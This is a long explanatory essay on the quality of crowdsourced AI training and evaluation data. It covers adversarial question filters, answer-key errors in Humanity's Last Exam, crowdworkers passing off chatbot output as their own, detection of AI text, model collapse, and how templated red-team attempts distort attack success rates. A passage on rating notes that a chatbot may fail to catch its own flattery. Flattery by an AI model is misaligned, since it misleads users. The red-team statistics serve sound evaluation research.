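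The questions that had fooled BERT were usually worse training material than the random sample of questions from the same people. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding. They did not test another possible explanation, that the questions that fooled BERT were more often ambiguous or mislabelled.

The bonus also changed what people asked about. In samples of equal size, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the adversarial ones and only 50 of those that had fooled BERT. Questions beginning with "who" became rarer too. BERT was probably good at dates and names, and workers who noticed this had good reason to ask about something else. A few people wrote puzzles about the passage's text, such as asking for the number one less than the largest number in it, although the instructions forbade this. This puzzle works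 as a template because it fits any passage with numbers in it.

DROP shows the same limit. Its workers could submit only questions that a model of the time got wrong, yet most of the final questions were still "How many" questions, like the requester's samples. A worker who finds one kind of question that the model can't answer has no reason to look for another.

Because people were assigned at random, these differences must come from the adversarial scheme and not from who chose it. But the scheme combined a model to play against with a bonus for beating it, and no group had one without the other, so the study can't show whether people would have written the same questions for a flat fee.

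### A reader in a hurry as the filter

For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) used people under time pressure as the filter instead of a model. They wanted multiple-choice questions about articles averaging around 5,000 tokens. Models of the time did so badly on texts this long that writers would have learned very little from a model's wrong answer. Writers could also judge more easily what would be difficult for another person than for a model.

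The 22 writers came from Upwork, and most had a degree or professional experience in literature or teaching. Each read an article and wrote ten questions with four options each. Five Mechanical Turk workers then tried each question under a time limit. After reading the question, they had 40 seconds to skim or search the article and five more to choose an answer. Another three or five workers read the whole article without a time limit, answered the questions and marked any that were ambiguous.

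A question counted as hard if most of the hurried readers missed it and most of the careful ones got it right. Writers earned a bonus for these questions, which brought their average pay to $21.05 an hour. They couldn't reliably earn it with ambiguous questions or wrong official answers, because the careful readers would usually miss those questions too. Hurried readers earned $0.20 for every correct answer, and careful readers earned $0.50 for each question where both their answer and their judgment of its clarity matched the majority.

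Pang and colleagues kept 6,737 of 7,620 questions, and half of those were hard. New readers without a time limit answered 89.1 percent of the hard questions correctly and 97.0 percent of the others. The best model answered 55.4 percent of all the questions correctly and 46.7 percent of the hard ones. These results are from 2021, and current models can process far longer texts.

This filter leaves one of the four routes open. A writer can still ask about a small detail deep in a long article, which somebody with 40 seconds will not find even if one sentence contains the answer. Careful readers judged that 26.1 percent of the hard questions needed at least a third of the article, compared with 21.7 percent of the easy ones, a small difference for a filter meant to select for broad understanding. *L-Eval* (2023), a later benchmark that reused 202 of the questions, found that a few extracted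 paragraphs were enough to answer most questions in the dataset. It also had to correct or delete some questions with errors. Checking made the original dataset expensive, at $9.10 a question.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test with a model filter, collected 2,500 public questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, who were mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees rather than ordinary crowdworkers. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question was accepted could also be a co-author of the paper. The exam is therefore evidence of how the incentive to pass a filter affects specialists competing for prizes and credit, rather than crowdworkers earning a low piece rate.

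Contributors first tested each question on several leading models. Every model had to fail a question with a short written answer, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed. If each attempt was a separate question and 3 percent had wrong official answers, those questions could have made up 16 percent of the ones that passed.

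Reviewers with graduate degrees were supposed to catch such errors. Each question received one to three reviews before organisers or trained experts gave final approval. But the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify the full explanation of an answer if that would take more than five minutes. Many of these questions took specialist knowledge to write, so reviewers could often check a question's form in that time but not its answer.

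In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for searching the scientific literature, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports its conclusion that about 29 percent of the questions had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published research. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) adds that FutureHouse checked 321 text-only questions using its own literature-searching agent and outside experts. Published research directly contradicted around 30 percent of the answers and supported around half, and the other fifth depended on interpretation. Ríos traces the errors to the rule that models had to fail a question for it to be accepted.

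The organisers replied in a later version of their paper. They had several experts review a set of chemistry, biology and health questions, gave the original contributors a chance to respond, and found disagreement with about 18 percent of the answers. The figure rose to 25 percent, close to FutureHouse's result, when they counted every question on which at least one expert disagreed. For the whole public exam they estimate 15.4 percent, based on a sample of 200 questions, which leaves a margin of about five points either way.

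The reply is persuasive in part. In several cases one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter but that the others had missed, so a lone objection is weak evidence of an error. Other parts are less reassuring. Phan and colleagues explain that some answers rest on contributors' own experiments and are hard to confirm from the literature. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether those answers are right. Phan and colleagues also say that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, not a perfect answer, and that it was crucial to tell reviewers this, but their standard instructions to models don't mention it.

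Between about a sixth and a third of the chemistry and biology answers are open to serious dispute, depending on who counts as a dissenter. The model filter probably contributed, for the reason shown in the formula, as did the five-minute limit. Neither audit included comparable questions written without the filter, so the filter's effect can't be isolated.

The organisers paid people who reported errors, recruited students to solve a sample of questions in full, and removed questions that a web search could easily answer. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating. FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted questions. In February 2026 a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba published another systematic check and revision, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Developers who report a score on the exam now have to say which version they used.

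### How wrong answers distort scores

When the first models took the exam, errors in its answer key made little difference. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0 percent, and a score of 9 percent would have led to much the same conclusions. The errors matter much more once models get most of the sound questions right.

Let e now be the share of wrong official answers in the finished test. A model that knew everything would be marked wrong on those questions and score 1 − e, or 85 percent if e is 15 percent. A model that scores higher, say 92 percent, has either made the same mistakes as the question writers or learned the official answers, which is possible with any public test. Phan and colleagues keep a private set of questions partly to detect models that have learned the public answers.

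For models below the ceiling, the score is

S = (1 − e)·a + e·m

Here, *a* is the share of sound questions that the model gets right, and *m* is the share of wrong official answers that it happens to match. For example, a test might have 1,000 questions, 150 of which have a wrong official answer.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound questions right, of 850 | 765 (90%) | 731 (86%) |
| Wrong official answers matched, of 150 | 3 (2%) | 45 (30%) |
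| Reported score | 76.8% | 77.6% |

Model A scores four points higher than Model B on the valid questions but lower on the test as a whole. Model B may have matched more of the writers' wrong answers because it picked up the same common misconception, or because the test leaked into its training data. If both models matched wrong answers equally often, Model A would rank first, but its lead would shrink from 4 points to 3.4.

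The closer two models' true scores are, the more easily errors in the test can reverse their ranking. If Model A is truly one point better, Model B would need to match only about 6 percentage points more of the wrong answers than Model A to overtake it. Published comparisons between leading models often depend on gaps this small, and a larger test doesn't help if it contains the same proportion of errors.

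### Replacing the writers with a model

A requester might avoid this problem by having a language model write the questions, since a model has no hourly pay to increase. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) tried this in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* with two human-written reading tests, DROP and CondaQA, which is about the meaning of negation. One reason they give for considering the switch is that some crowdworkers reuse patterns to raise their hourly pay.

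GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model, did poorly when it wrote questions from the instructions meant for people. After several rounds of rewriting the prompts and filtering the results, one of the researchers judged 73 percent of its CondaQA questions and 89 percent of its DROP questions valid. Sixteen language researchers then compared human and machine questions without knowing which were which. They often saw no difference, but when they did, they preferred the machine's questions slightly more often. The machine's questions followed the guidelines more closely.

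Those questions were also easier. The table shows five models' scores on the human and machine versions. Scores are accuracy for CondaQA and overlap with the official answer for DROP.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, machine | DROP, human | DROP, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
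| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

On CondaQA, GPT-4o ranked last on the human-written questions and first on the machine-written ones, but the samples were small, so some of the changes in ranking may be chance. On DROP, all five models kept their order. The human-written DROP questions were much harder, but some of the extra difficulty may come from the model filter they had passed rather than from having human writers. Gill and colleagues deliberately did not use a filter for their machine-written questions.

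They suspect that the machine-written questions followed systematic patterns or were less creative than the human ones. They did not count patterns, but the human questions in CondaQA were considerably longer. Prompting for harder questions would bring back the original problem, because someone would still have to check whether each question was hard or merely wrong, and the models could not yet do that reliably for their own questions.

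## Workers who submit chatbot output as their own

Gill and colleagues used a language model openly and checked its output, but crowdworkers can have a model do their task without telling the requester, who is paying for human work. In 2023 an annotator in Kenya told the journalist Josh Dzieza that ChatGPT let him finish $10 tasks in minutes and still get high marks for quality. He was using it to rate another chatbot's responses on seven criteria, according to a passage quoted in *Coprophagia Is Bad For You* (2026), a blog post about AI training data.

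Most of the shortcuts in earlier sections leave signs that a requester can find. A template repeats its wording, copied text matches its source, and hurried writing is often short or clumsy. Chatbot output, by contrast, is fluent, on topic and as long as the instructions require. A worker who wanted 40 insults for Anthropic's 2022 task could now ask a chatbot for 40 differently worded requests with a plan for each, and a search for near-duplicates might find none of them.

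The chatbot also saves time, but this matters less when rejection is expensive. In the earlier $8.50 example, if rejection costs the worker another $50, cutting the shortcut from three minutes to one lowers the acceptance chance needed to make it worthwhile only from 0.87 to 0.86. In such cases, the chatbot helps the worker mainly by making acceptance more likely.

### Two studies from 2023

*Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gave an early estimate of how many crowdworkers submit chatbot output as their own. Around 1 June 2023, the researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise a medical research abstract in about 100 words, a task they expected to take four minutes. The task is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. It came from an older study of how information gets lost when people retell it, for which machine-written summaries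 would have been useless. They collected 46 different summaries from 44 workers.

GPTZero, a commercial detector, recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers made with ChatGPT, so they trained a classifier for this one task. Its examples of human writing were the original abstracts and 128 summaries from the older study, which predated ChatGPT. Its examples of machine writing were 320 ChatGPT summaries of the same abstracts. The classifier was right 99 percent of the time on summaries held back from training.

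The classifier gave each new summary a probability of being machine-written. With a cutoff of 50 percent, 21 of the 46 summaries (46 percent) counted as machine-written, and with a cutoff of 98 percent, 15 did (33 percent). The often-quoted range of 33 to 46 percent comes from these two counts, but with so few summaries the confidence intervals run from 20 to 61 percent.

The researchers had also logged keystrokes and pasting, but kept this record out of the classifier to use as a separate check. Five workers had typed their whole summary into the box, and the classifier labelled all five as human. Another 13 had pasted text that shared little with the abstract, and the classifier labelled ten of those as synthetic, even at the stricter threshold. Pasting alone was weak evidence of chatbot use, because 41 of the 46 summaries involved pasting, often of phrases from the abstract.

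*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) repeated the task in July 2023 with 168 workers on Prolific and got estimates of 33 to 35 percent. The study then randomly assigned another 720 workers to nine versions of the task, each combining one of three kinds of request with one of three kinds of obstacle. The table shows the estimated share of summaries that came from a language model.

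| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Request to use "your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request not to use a language model | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either obstacle cut the classifier's estimate of chatbot use by a little over 40 percent, but nothing eliminated chatbot use. Without obstacles, the direct request reduced the share of workers who admitted using ChatGPT from 15.8 to 3.0 percent, while the classifier's estimate fell only from 27.6 to 24.0 percent. Each group had about 80 people, so these figures are rough, but the request may have discouraged admissions more than use. Across the experiment, 31 workers revealed that they had used ChatGPT by finishing impossibly fast or pasting leftover text from its website, but only 11 of them admitted it.

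Summaries that the classifier labelled synthetic were much more alike than the others, scoring 45.6 percent on a measure of homogeneity against 27.1 percent. Part of that gap could come from the classifier itself, since it was trained on ChatGPT's style and will pick out texts that share it. The synthetic summaries also kept more of the abstracts' essential keywords, 40.1 percent compared with 31.2 percent for the human ones, and in the older study keyword retention had closely tracked people's judgments of quality. Among summaries labelled human, those by workers the researchers had directly asked not to use a language model kept fewer keywords.

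### Estimates since 2025

Both studies describe workers' habits in the first year of ChatGPT, on a task the researchers chose because chatbots were good at it. Later estimates range from 1 percent to more than 80 percent, depending on the platform, the task and what the researchers counted.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy to workers on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They flagged people who admitted using a language model or whose copying and pasting suggested it. They flagged 8 percent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 percent on Mechanical Turk, though every participant had an approval rating above 98 percent. However, two in five of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, and nobody on Prolific did. Many of the Mechanical Turk responses may have come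 from coordinated accounts, so the 83.7 percent figure is a warning about the platform more than a measure of how often ordinary workers submit chatbot output.

The largest study, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), checked workers' ChatGPT histories instead of guessing from the text of their answers. 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly donated these histories and their records of paid work. The researchers matched the two by time, and a language model judged whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer. The model flagged 7,100 of 712,930 submissions, or 1.0 percent, with no detectable rise between December 2022 and February 2026.

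| Source | Platform and date | Task | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | Medical summary | Summaries, by classifier | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, July 2023 | Medical summary | Summaries, by classifier | 33–35% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, 2025 | Privacy survey | Workers, by pasting or admission | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, 2025 | Privacy survey | Workers, by pasting or admission | 84% |
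| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, July 2026 | Any study | Workers who say they have ever done it | 11% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, 2022–2026 | Any study | Submissions, from chat histories | 1% |

Self-reports vary just as much. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites Zhang and colleagues, who found that 34 percent of participants on one large platform had used language models for open-ended survey questions. In a June 2026 survey of German residents for *Hybrid Panels* (2026), only 6 percent said they had used AI to write or choose answers.

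Some of these differences arise from whether a study counts workers or submissions. The 408 workers had made about 1,750 submissions each, so 68 percent of them could have used ChatGPT at least once while 99 percent of their submissions remained free of it. The task matters too, because most studies on Prolific do not involve summarising medical abstracts. It is harder to tell how much dishonest answers contribute. If the weekly ChatGPT users in the 2026 survey of Prolific workers had resembled the 408 donors, about 43 percent of everyone surveyed would have used a chatbot at least once, yet only 11 percent said they had. An indirect method that hid individual answers raised the figure only to 14 percent. The donors may have been unusually heavy users, or people may forget asking ChatGPT a single question two years earlier.

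The 1 percent could be too low, because three-quarters of the donors also used other AI services whose records the researchers didn't have. It could also overstate the rate for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT regularly. The figure includes any help that contributed to an answer, whether or not the study allowed it.

The 21 heaviest AI users, 5 percent of the sample, made 64 percent of the AI-assisted submissions, more than 200 each. Researchers approved 99.6 percent of assisted submissions and 99.7 percent of the rest. Requesters paid the worker in all 60 cases where the study's instructions clearly prohibited AI and a payment decision had been made. By the earlier inequality, an acceptance chance that high makes the shortcut worthwhile even with a $50 penalty.

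About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed-form answers, which Prolific's own AI detector does not screen. In 55 percent of the assisted submissions, ChatGPT supplied an attitude, preference, evaluation or something else the study was meant to collect from the person.

### Accounts from inside the AI data industry

These estimates come from surveys and academic studies. For people hired to train commercial models, the evidence is mostly leaked documents and anonymous interviews.

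The earliest of these accounts concerns Scale AI's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. In 2025, Inc. magazine reported on internal documents it had obtained about a programme that was supposed to employ experts. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, by Landymore, summarises that report for the technology site Futurism. The documents described contributors who submitted gibberish, wrong information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Former contractors said that many of them were paid anyway, and that some whom the company removed came back by disguising their location. Scale told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a company can pay for a lot of spam and still filter it out. Inc.'s report doesn't establish how much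 spam reached Google.

In June 2026 Matthew Sparkes of New Scientist interviewed workers who admitted using chatbots for AI training tasks. HuffPost Greece summarises three of the interviews, all under false names. "Alice" said every company she had worked for forbade using chatbots, and that only careless people got caught, because anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid the usual signs of AI writing. "Bob" had used AI against the rules and was then promoted to a job that included catching others, partly by looking through random screenshots of their desktops. "Carol" began by having a chatbot check her work against the guidelines, because she was terrified of losing her income, and eventually put everything through one.

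The most recent account is a 404 Media report from September 2026, which also included the contractor described in the section on careless ratings who sometimes rated at random. Cox spoke to three other contractors on OpenAI projects and saw internal documents, one of which indicated that such projects can involve more than 10,000 people. Two of the three said contractors had lost their work for using AI, and one provided what they said was their own termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their submissions. Mercor, which had employed two of the three, said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

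One contractor told Cox that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. None of the three reports gives a count, so they show that the practice exists at several companies and that employers take it seriously, but not how much of the data it affects. Low pay is a common explanation, and Alice told New Scientist that companies wanting quality data should offer quality contracts. But pay may not explain every case. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* mentions reported pay of more than $50 an hour on some OpenAI assignments, though it doesn't say that the dismissed contractors earned that much.

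### Can software recognise AI text?

Scale advised supervisors to check entries with ZeroGPT, a detector of AI text. The rules that Cox saw for people reviewing OpenAI contractors' work prohibit all such tools because "they are not reliable". Most published tests support the ban. OpenAI's own detector recognised only 26 percent of machine-written text in 2023. Xu and Malkin cite later studies that found detectors unreliable or even unusable in realistic conditions, and add that survey answers are often too short for detectors to analyse well. One team had better results, but with longer narrative answers and a model tuned separately for each question.

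When few workers are cheating, even a good detector is wrong about many of the entries it flags. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of machine-written entries and wrongly flags 2 percent of human-written ones. If 1 percent of 10,000 entries are machine-written, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 198, so about two-thirds of its flags are wrong. That share falls to about 4 percent if a third of the entries are machine-written.

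Estimating the overall share is easier, because a researcher can correct for known errors. Let F be the share of entries that the detector flags, s the share of machine text it catches and f the share of human text it wrongly flags. The true share of machine text is then

p = (F − f) / (s − f)

In the first example, F is 2.88 percent and the formula recovers the correct 1 percent. But if the detector actually flags 3 percent of human text and the researcher assumes 2 percent, the estimate is 2.1 percent, more than double the true figure. A researcher can check f on writing from before chatbots were common. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) tested its methods on seven surveys, four of them from 2021, when respondents could not have used ChatGPT.

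OpenAI's reviewers have to use their own judgment instead. They look for repetitive words, heavy use of dashes and very fast work. Under the rules, they must consider the overall pattern and not reveal what made them suspicious. Two researchers who rated the drone survey in a similar way mostly agreed with the pasting records and self-reports, but 11 people flagged on that evidence looked human to them, and six who had been cleared did not. Reviewers may also catch only careless workers, since Alice tells her chatbot to leave out the signs they look for.

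Workers wrongly accused of cheating can lose their income. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes spreadsheets that labelled some contractors as "cheating" and other documents that named people "mistakenly banned". The article doesn't say whether suspected AI use was the reason.

### What the requester loses

A requester who asks three people to judge a response is paying for three separate opinions. If two of them ask the same chatbot and it gives both the same answer, the chatbot decides the majority. When a share c of raters do this, the chance that at least two out of three have done so is

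3c²(1 − c) + c³

If 1 percent of raters use a chatbot and three raters decide each judgment by majority vote, chatbot users form the majority in about 3 judgments in 10,000. If one-third use one, the rate in the 2023 summaries, they form the majority in 26 percent. The raters will also agree more often, so a requester who treats agreement as a sign of quality may think the data have improved.

The loss is worse if the chatbot shares the faults that the raters are supposed to find. Some OpenAI contractors check whether ChatGPT's replies flatter the user too much. A contractor who passes this question to ChatGPT is relying on the model to detect its own flattery. When it fails, the requester receives what looks like a person's approval of the reply, and training on that approval can reinforce the flattery. A competitor's model introduces different errors, which the requester will also mistake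 for human judgment.

Chatbots may also narrow what people write. On the drone survey, answers from suspected chatbot users mentioned more themes than other people's (a median of four versus one) but resembled one another more closely. When Xu and Malkin asked whom participants would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected users chose a scientist or technologist, six of them Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 participants chose a scientist or technologist, and most named relatives, friends or performers. But 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk and nearly everyone else came from Prolific, so coordinated accounts could explain some of the similarity.

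Switching between chatbots might not restore much variety. The blog post about training data also describes a study by Hamilton and Mimno, who used five prompts to collect 20,000 stories from four developers' models. The same 11 words, including the name Elias and the occupation lighthouse keeper, appeared in more than 88 percent of the stories, with little difference between models. Hamilton traces Elias partly to a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, 166 of which contain the name. Developers trained models on that collection and then used those models to write more training data. If he is right, this helped spread the name from those few conversations through much of the industry.

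### The limits of the "model collapse" argument

News reports about workers who use chatbots often warn of model collapse, a gradual loss of quality in models trained on other models' output. Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that indiscriminate training of this kind causes irreversible defects because the "tails" of the original data, meaning the rare material, disappear. Science News' *Here’s why turning to AI to train future AIs* gives the example of a model that becomes very good at describing furry cats while losing less common information.

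Clark (2023) wrote in *Import AI 333* that the early version of this research shows developers can break a model by training it exclusively on AI output, but that they can still use some synthetic data. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told *New Scientist* that model collapse is the worst case and probably isn't happening in practice, because even 10 percent human data is enough to avoid it.

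A simple model shows how human data help, and what 10 percent might fail to prevent. Let p be the share of human texts that contain some rare word, and f_t the share of a model's texts that contain it after t rounds of training. In each round, a fraction h of the data is new human writing and the rest comes from the previous model. Suppose every model uses the word only b times as often as its training data do, where b is less than 1. Then

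f_(t+1) = b·[h·p + (1 − h)·f_t]

With no human data, the word eventually disappears. With some, its frequency settles at

f = b·h·p / [1 − b·(1 − h)]

If b is 0.9 and a tenth of each round's data is human, the word survives but ends up 47 percent as common as in human writing. With half the data human, it ends up 82 percent as common. Real models are far more complicated, but the calculation illustrates how a little human data can prevent total loss and still leave rare material much scarcer than in human writing.

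Workers who paste chatbot text into a dataset usually add one round of another company's output to a collection that contains plenty of human writing, which also differs from what the collapse experiments tested. If a third of the entries are machine-written and use a rare word 90 percent as often as people do, the word becomes about 3 percent less common in the dataset. Developers deliberately add synthetic data too, so workers may contribute only a small part of the synthetic text. The Elias stories that Cox mentions as a sign of collapse show models sharing a habit, which is a milder problem. As IBTimes Australia points out, the dismissals don't prove that anything has collapsed at OpenAI.

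Human text elsewhere in the training data does not fully solve the problem, though. Developers buy preference data because web pages don't contain the judgments they need. If chatbots made most of the ratings for one skill, a large collection of human-written articles would not correct them. The simpler and better argument against undisclosed chatbot use is therefore that the requester paid for human judgment and received something else.

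### When AI help is legitimate

Chatbot use does not always defeat the purpose of a task. A requester who needs accurate summaries may be better off with the chatbot-assisted ones, which kept more keywords. Veselovsky and colleagues warn against treating all use as cheating and ask whether text corrected by a spellchecker counts as synthetic. Xu and Malkin cite interviews with 17 participants in online studies, in which people said they used language models to polish their answers, not to create them. Someone who knows a subject well but writes awkwardly in English may provide more useful data with that kind of help.

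Allowing chatbot use if workers disclose it would also let requesters keep assisted and unassisted entries apart, compare their quality and stop paying human rates for text they could generate themselves. Few researchers do this at present. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers said they had seen answers written by language models. Nine of the 44 said workers had volunteered that they used AI, and only one had explicitly allowed it. *Hybrid Panels* goes further and proposes survey panels that openly combine people with language models. In its German survey, 69 percent of respondents said they would be somewhat or very likely to join such a panel, fewer than for an ordinary one.

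Whether workers disclose AI use depends on whether they believe it is safe to be honest. Xu and Malkin told participants that their answer about AI use would not affect their pay. On Mechanical Turk, 38.8 percent admitted using AI, but on Prolific nobody did, including five people whose pasting had looked suspicious. Workers who expect to be dismissed for using AI have even less reason to admit it.

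If a rater discloses that ChatGPT chose the better response, the requester knows to discard the rating but still has no human one. A sensible rule would depend on what the requester is buying. It might allow help with grammar in a written explanation but require raters to make the choice themselves. The rules for OpenAI's reviewers are stricter and forbid even Grammarly and AI translation when they write feedback. A full ban is simpler to enforce than a rule about which kinds of help are allowed, but it hurts most the reviewers who think well and struggle to write in English.

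## How templates and careless answers change a dataset's statistics

Requesters don't catch every template, careless click or pasted chatbot answer, so some remain in the dataset when somebody computes an average or trains a model on it. The damage depends on how many remain and, often more, on whether their errors are in the same direction. The examples below use invented numbers.

### How much weight a template should get

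Suppose a requester collects 1,000 red-team attempts on one model. Of these, 600 are distinct, and 30 percent of them succeed. The other 400 come from a single template. If t is the template's share of the attempts, r its success rate and d the success rate of the distinct attempts, the pooled rate is

(1 − t)·d + t·r

| Template succeeds | Every attempt counts | Template counts once |
|---|---|---|
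| 5% of the time | 20% | 30% |
| 90% of the time | 54% | 30% |

The distinct attacks work equally well in both rows, yet one sentence moves the pooled rate from 20 to 54 percent.

Both columns are correct, but they measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an attack success rate is an estimate, and that researchers should first define what it estimates. That definition includes a distribution of goals, meaning which harmful requests matter and how often each one comes up. The pooled rate is the share of purchased attempts that succeeded, which helps in planning how many harmful transcripts reviewers will have to read. Counting the template once gives roughly the chance that a new idea from these workers will succeed.

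To predict how often a model will fail in public use, a developer needs to weight each type of request by how common it is there. If such insults make up 2 percent of hostile requests and the template works 90 percent of the time, the expected failure rate is 31 percent. If they make up half, it is 60 percent. A team that only wants to know what to fix may not need a rate and can count the 400 entries as one finding.

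Researchers who count each template once also need a rule for when a template has succeeded. If a dataset has 100 templates, each tried 40 times with a 5 percent chance of working on each try, the average success rate will be about 5 percent, but about 87 percent of the templates will work at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the success rate for a single try and the rate for the best of several tries as different quantities that researchers shouldn't compare.

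Templates can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose distinct attacks succeed 30 percent of the time on Model A and 35 percent on Model B, while the template succeeds 90 percent of the time on A and 5 percent on B. If each model receives 600 distinct attacks and 400 template attacks, the pooled success rates are 54 percent for A and 23 percent for B. Model B looks more than twice as safe, although most kinds of attack succeed slightly more often on it.

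### Four hundred entries worth two

Repetition also makes a figure look more precise than it is. Let σ² be the variance of one result, and ρ the correlation between any two results from the same template. The average of m such results has variance

(σ²/m) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the results were independent, the variance would be σ²/m. The term in square brackets is the design effect, which survey researchers have used since the 1960s to account for sampling people in groups. Dividing m by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent entries that would carry as much information. With 400 entries and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 200.5, so the template's entries carry about as much information as two independent ones. More copies would add barely any information, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ.

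The right correlation depends on the question. A researcher can treat the 400 attempts as 400 independent trials when measuring how often this one template works on this one model. But to estimate how often attacks work in general, the researcher has to treat the template as one draw from many possible ideas, which makes most of the 400 results redundant. The table uses the second approach, with a template that succeeds 90 percent of the time.

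| Calculation | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 attempts, treated as independent | 54% | 51–57% |
| All 1,000 attempts, template results correlated | 54% | 37–71% |
| The 600 distinct attempts only | 30% | 26–34% |

The template has 40 percent of the weight in the average but provides only as much information as two entries. The pooled rate is therefore only about as precise as one from 34 independent attempts, and it would have been more precise without the extra 400. The wide interval is also approximate, because the usual formula is unreliable with so little independent information.

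Even slight similarity among the members of a large group can make estimates less precise. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) treats all the texts by one person as a group and multiplies the width of the confidence interval by the square root of the design effect. The busiest workers in Anthropic's 2022 exercise averaged more than 600 attempts each. If the results of one worker's attempts had a hypothetical correlation of 0.01, 600 attempts would provide about as much information as 86 independent ones.

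*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, ran each prompt 20 times and found a correlation of 0.258 between results from the same prompt. The design effect was 5.9, so the study's 2,400 results were equivalent to 407 independent ones. Widening the confidence intervals to account for this would have been a mistake when comparing models, because every model had answered the same prompts, which made the differences between them easier to measure. A template that workers use equally often on two models can help in the same way, provided the question is how the models differ on that template.

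Many red-team test sets contain groups of related prompts, because their creators build them from a limited number of templates and paraphrases. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from the security vendor APIsec's research lab, calculates that in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, each prompt counts as 0.29 of an independent prompt. If a model gives no harmful reply to 520 independent prompts, its true rate of harmful replies is below 0.57 percent with 95 percent confidence. If the prompts come in groups like these, the limit rises to roughly 2 percent.

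The unit of counting also matters. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates an interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent, using the prompt as the unit. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't work out the rate per response. Kaur also argues that an expert who sends 100 probes, adjusting each based on the last, has run one trial, not 100. The same reasoning applies to a worker who keeps adapting a template until it works.

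Ordinary tests need the correction too. DROP has several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that account for such groups. The calculation treats each passage as one observation if the scores within it always agree, and gives the usual standard error if they are unrelated.

### Random raters and raters with a shortcut

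In preference data, careless answers can move the average itself. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, start from the earlier model of careful and random raters. If p is the share of careful raters who prefer a response and s is the share of answers given at random, the observed preference is

(1 − s)·p + s/2

With p at 0.70 and s at 0.3, the requester sees 0.64. The preferred response still wins, but its lead over an even split shrinks from 20 points to 14. Detecting the smaller lead takes about twice as many ratings, since the number needed grows roughly with 1/(1 − s)². If only 55 percent of careful raters prefer one response, it takes about 380 ratings for a 95 percent confidence interval to exclude a tie when everyone is careful, and about 780 when 30 percent of answers are random.

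A requester who knows s can undo the distortion by subtracting s/2 and dividing by 1 − s, though this doesn't restore the lost precision. One clue to s is how the votes split on the most obvious pairs. If 30 percent of answers are random, no response can win more than 85 percent of the votes on average, however bad the alternative is. The same paper describes another kind of careless rater, who notices large differences in quality but is less sensitive to small ones. These raters can still be almost unanimous on an obvious pair, so a requester who checks only easy pairs will underestimate how much they affect the results on close pairs.

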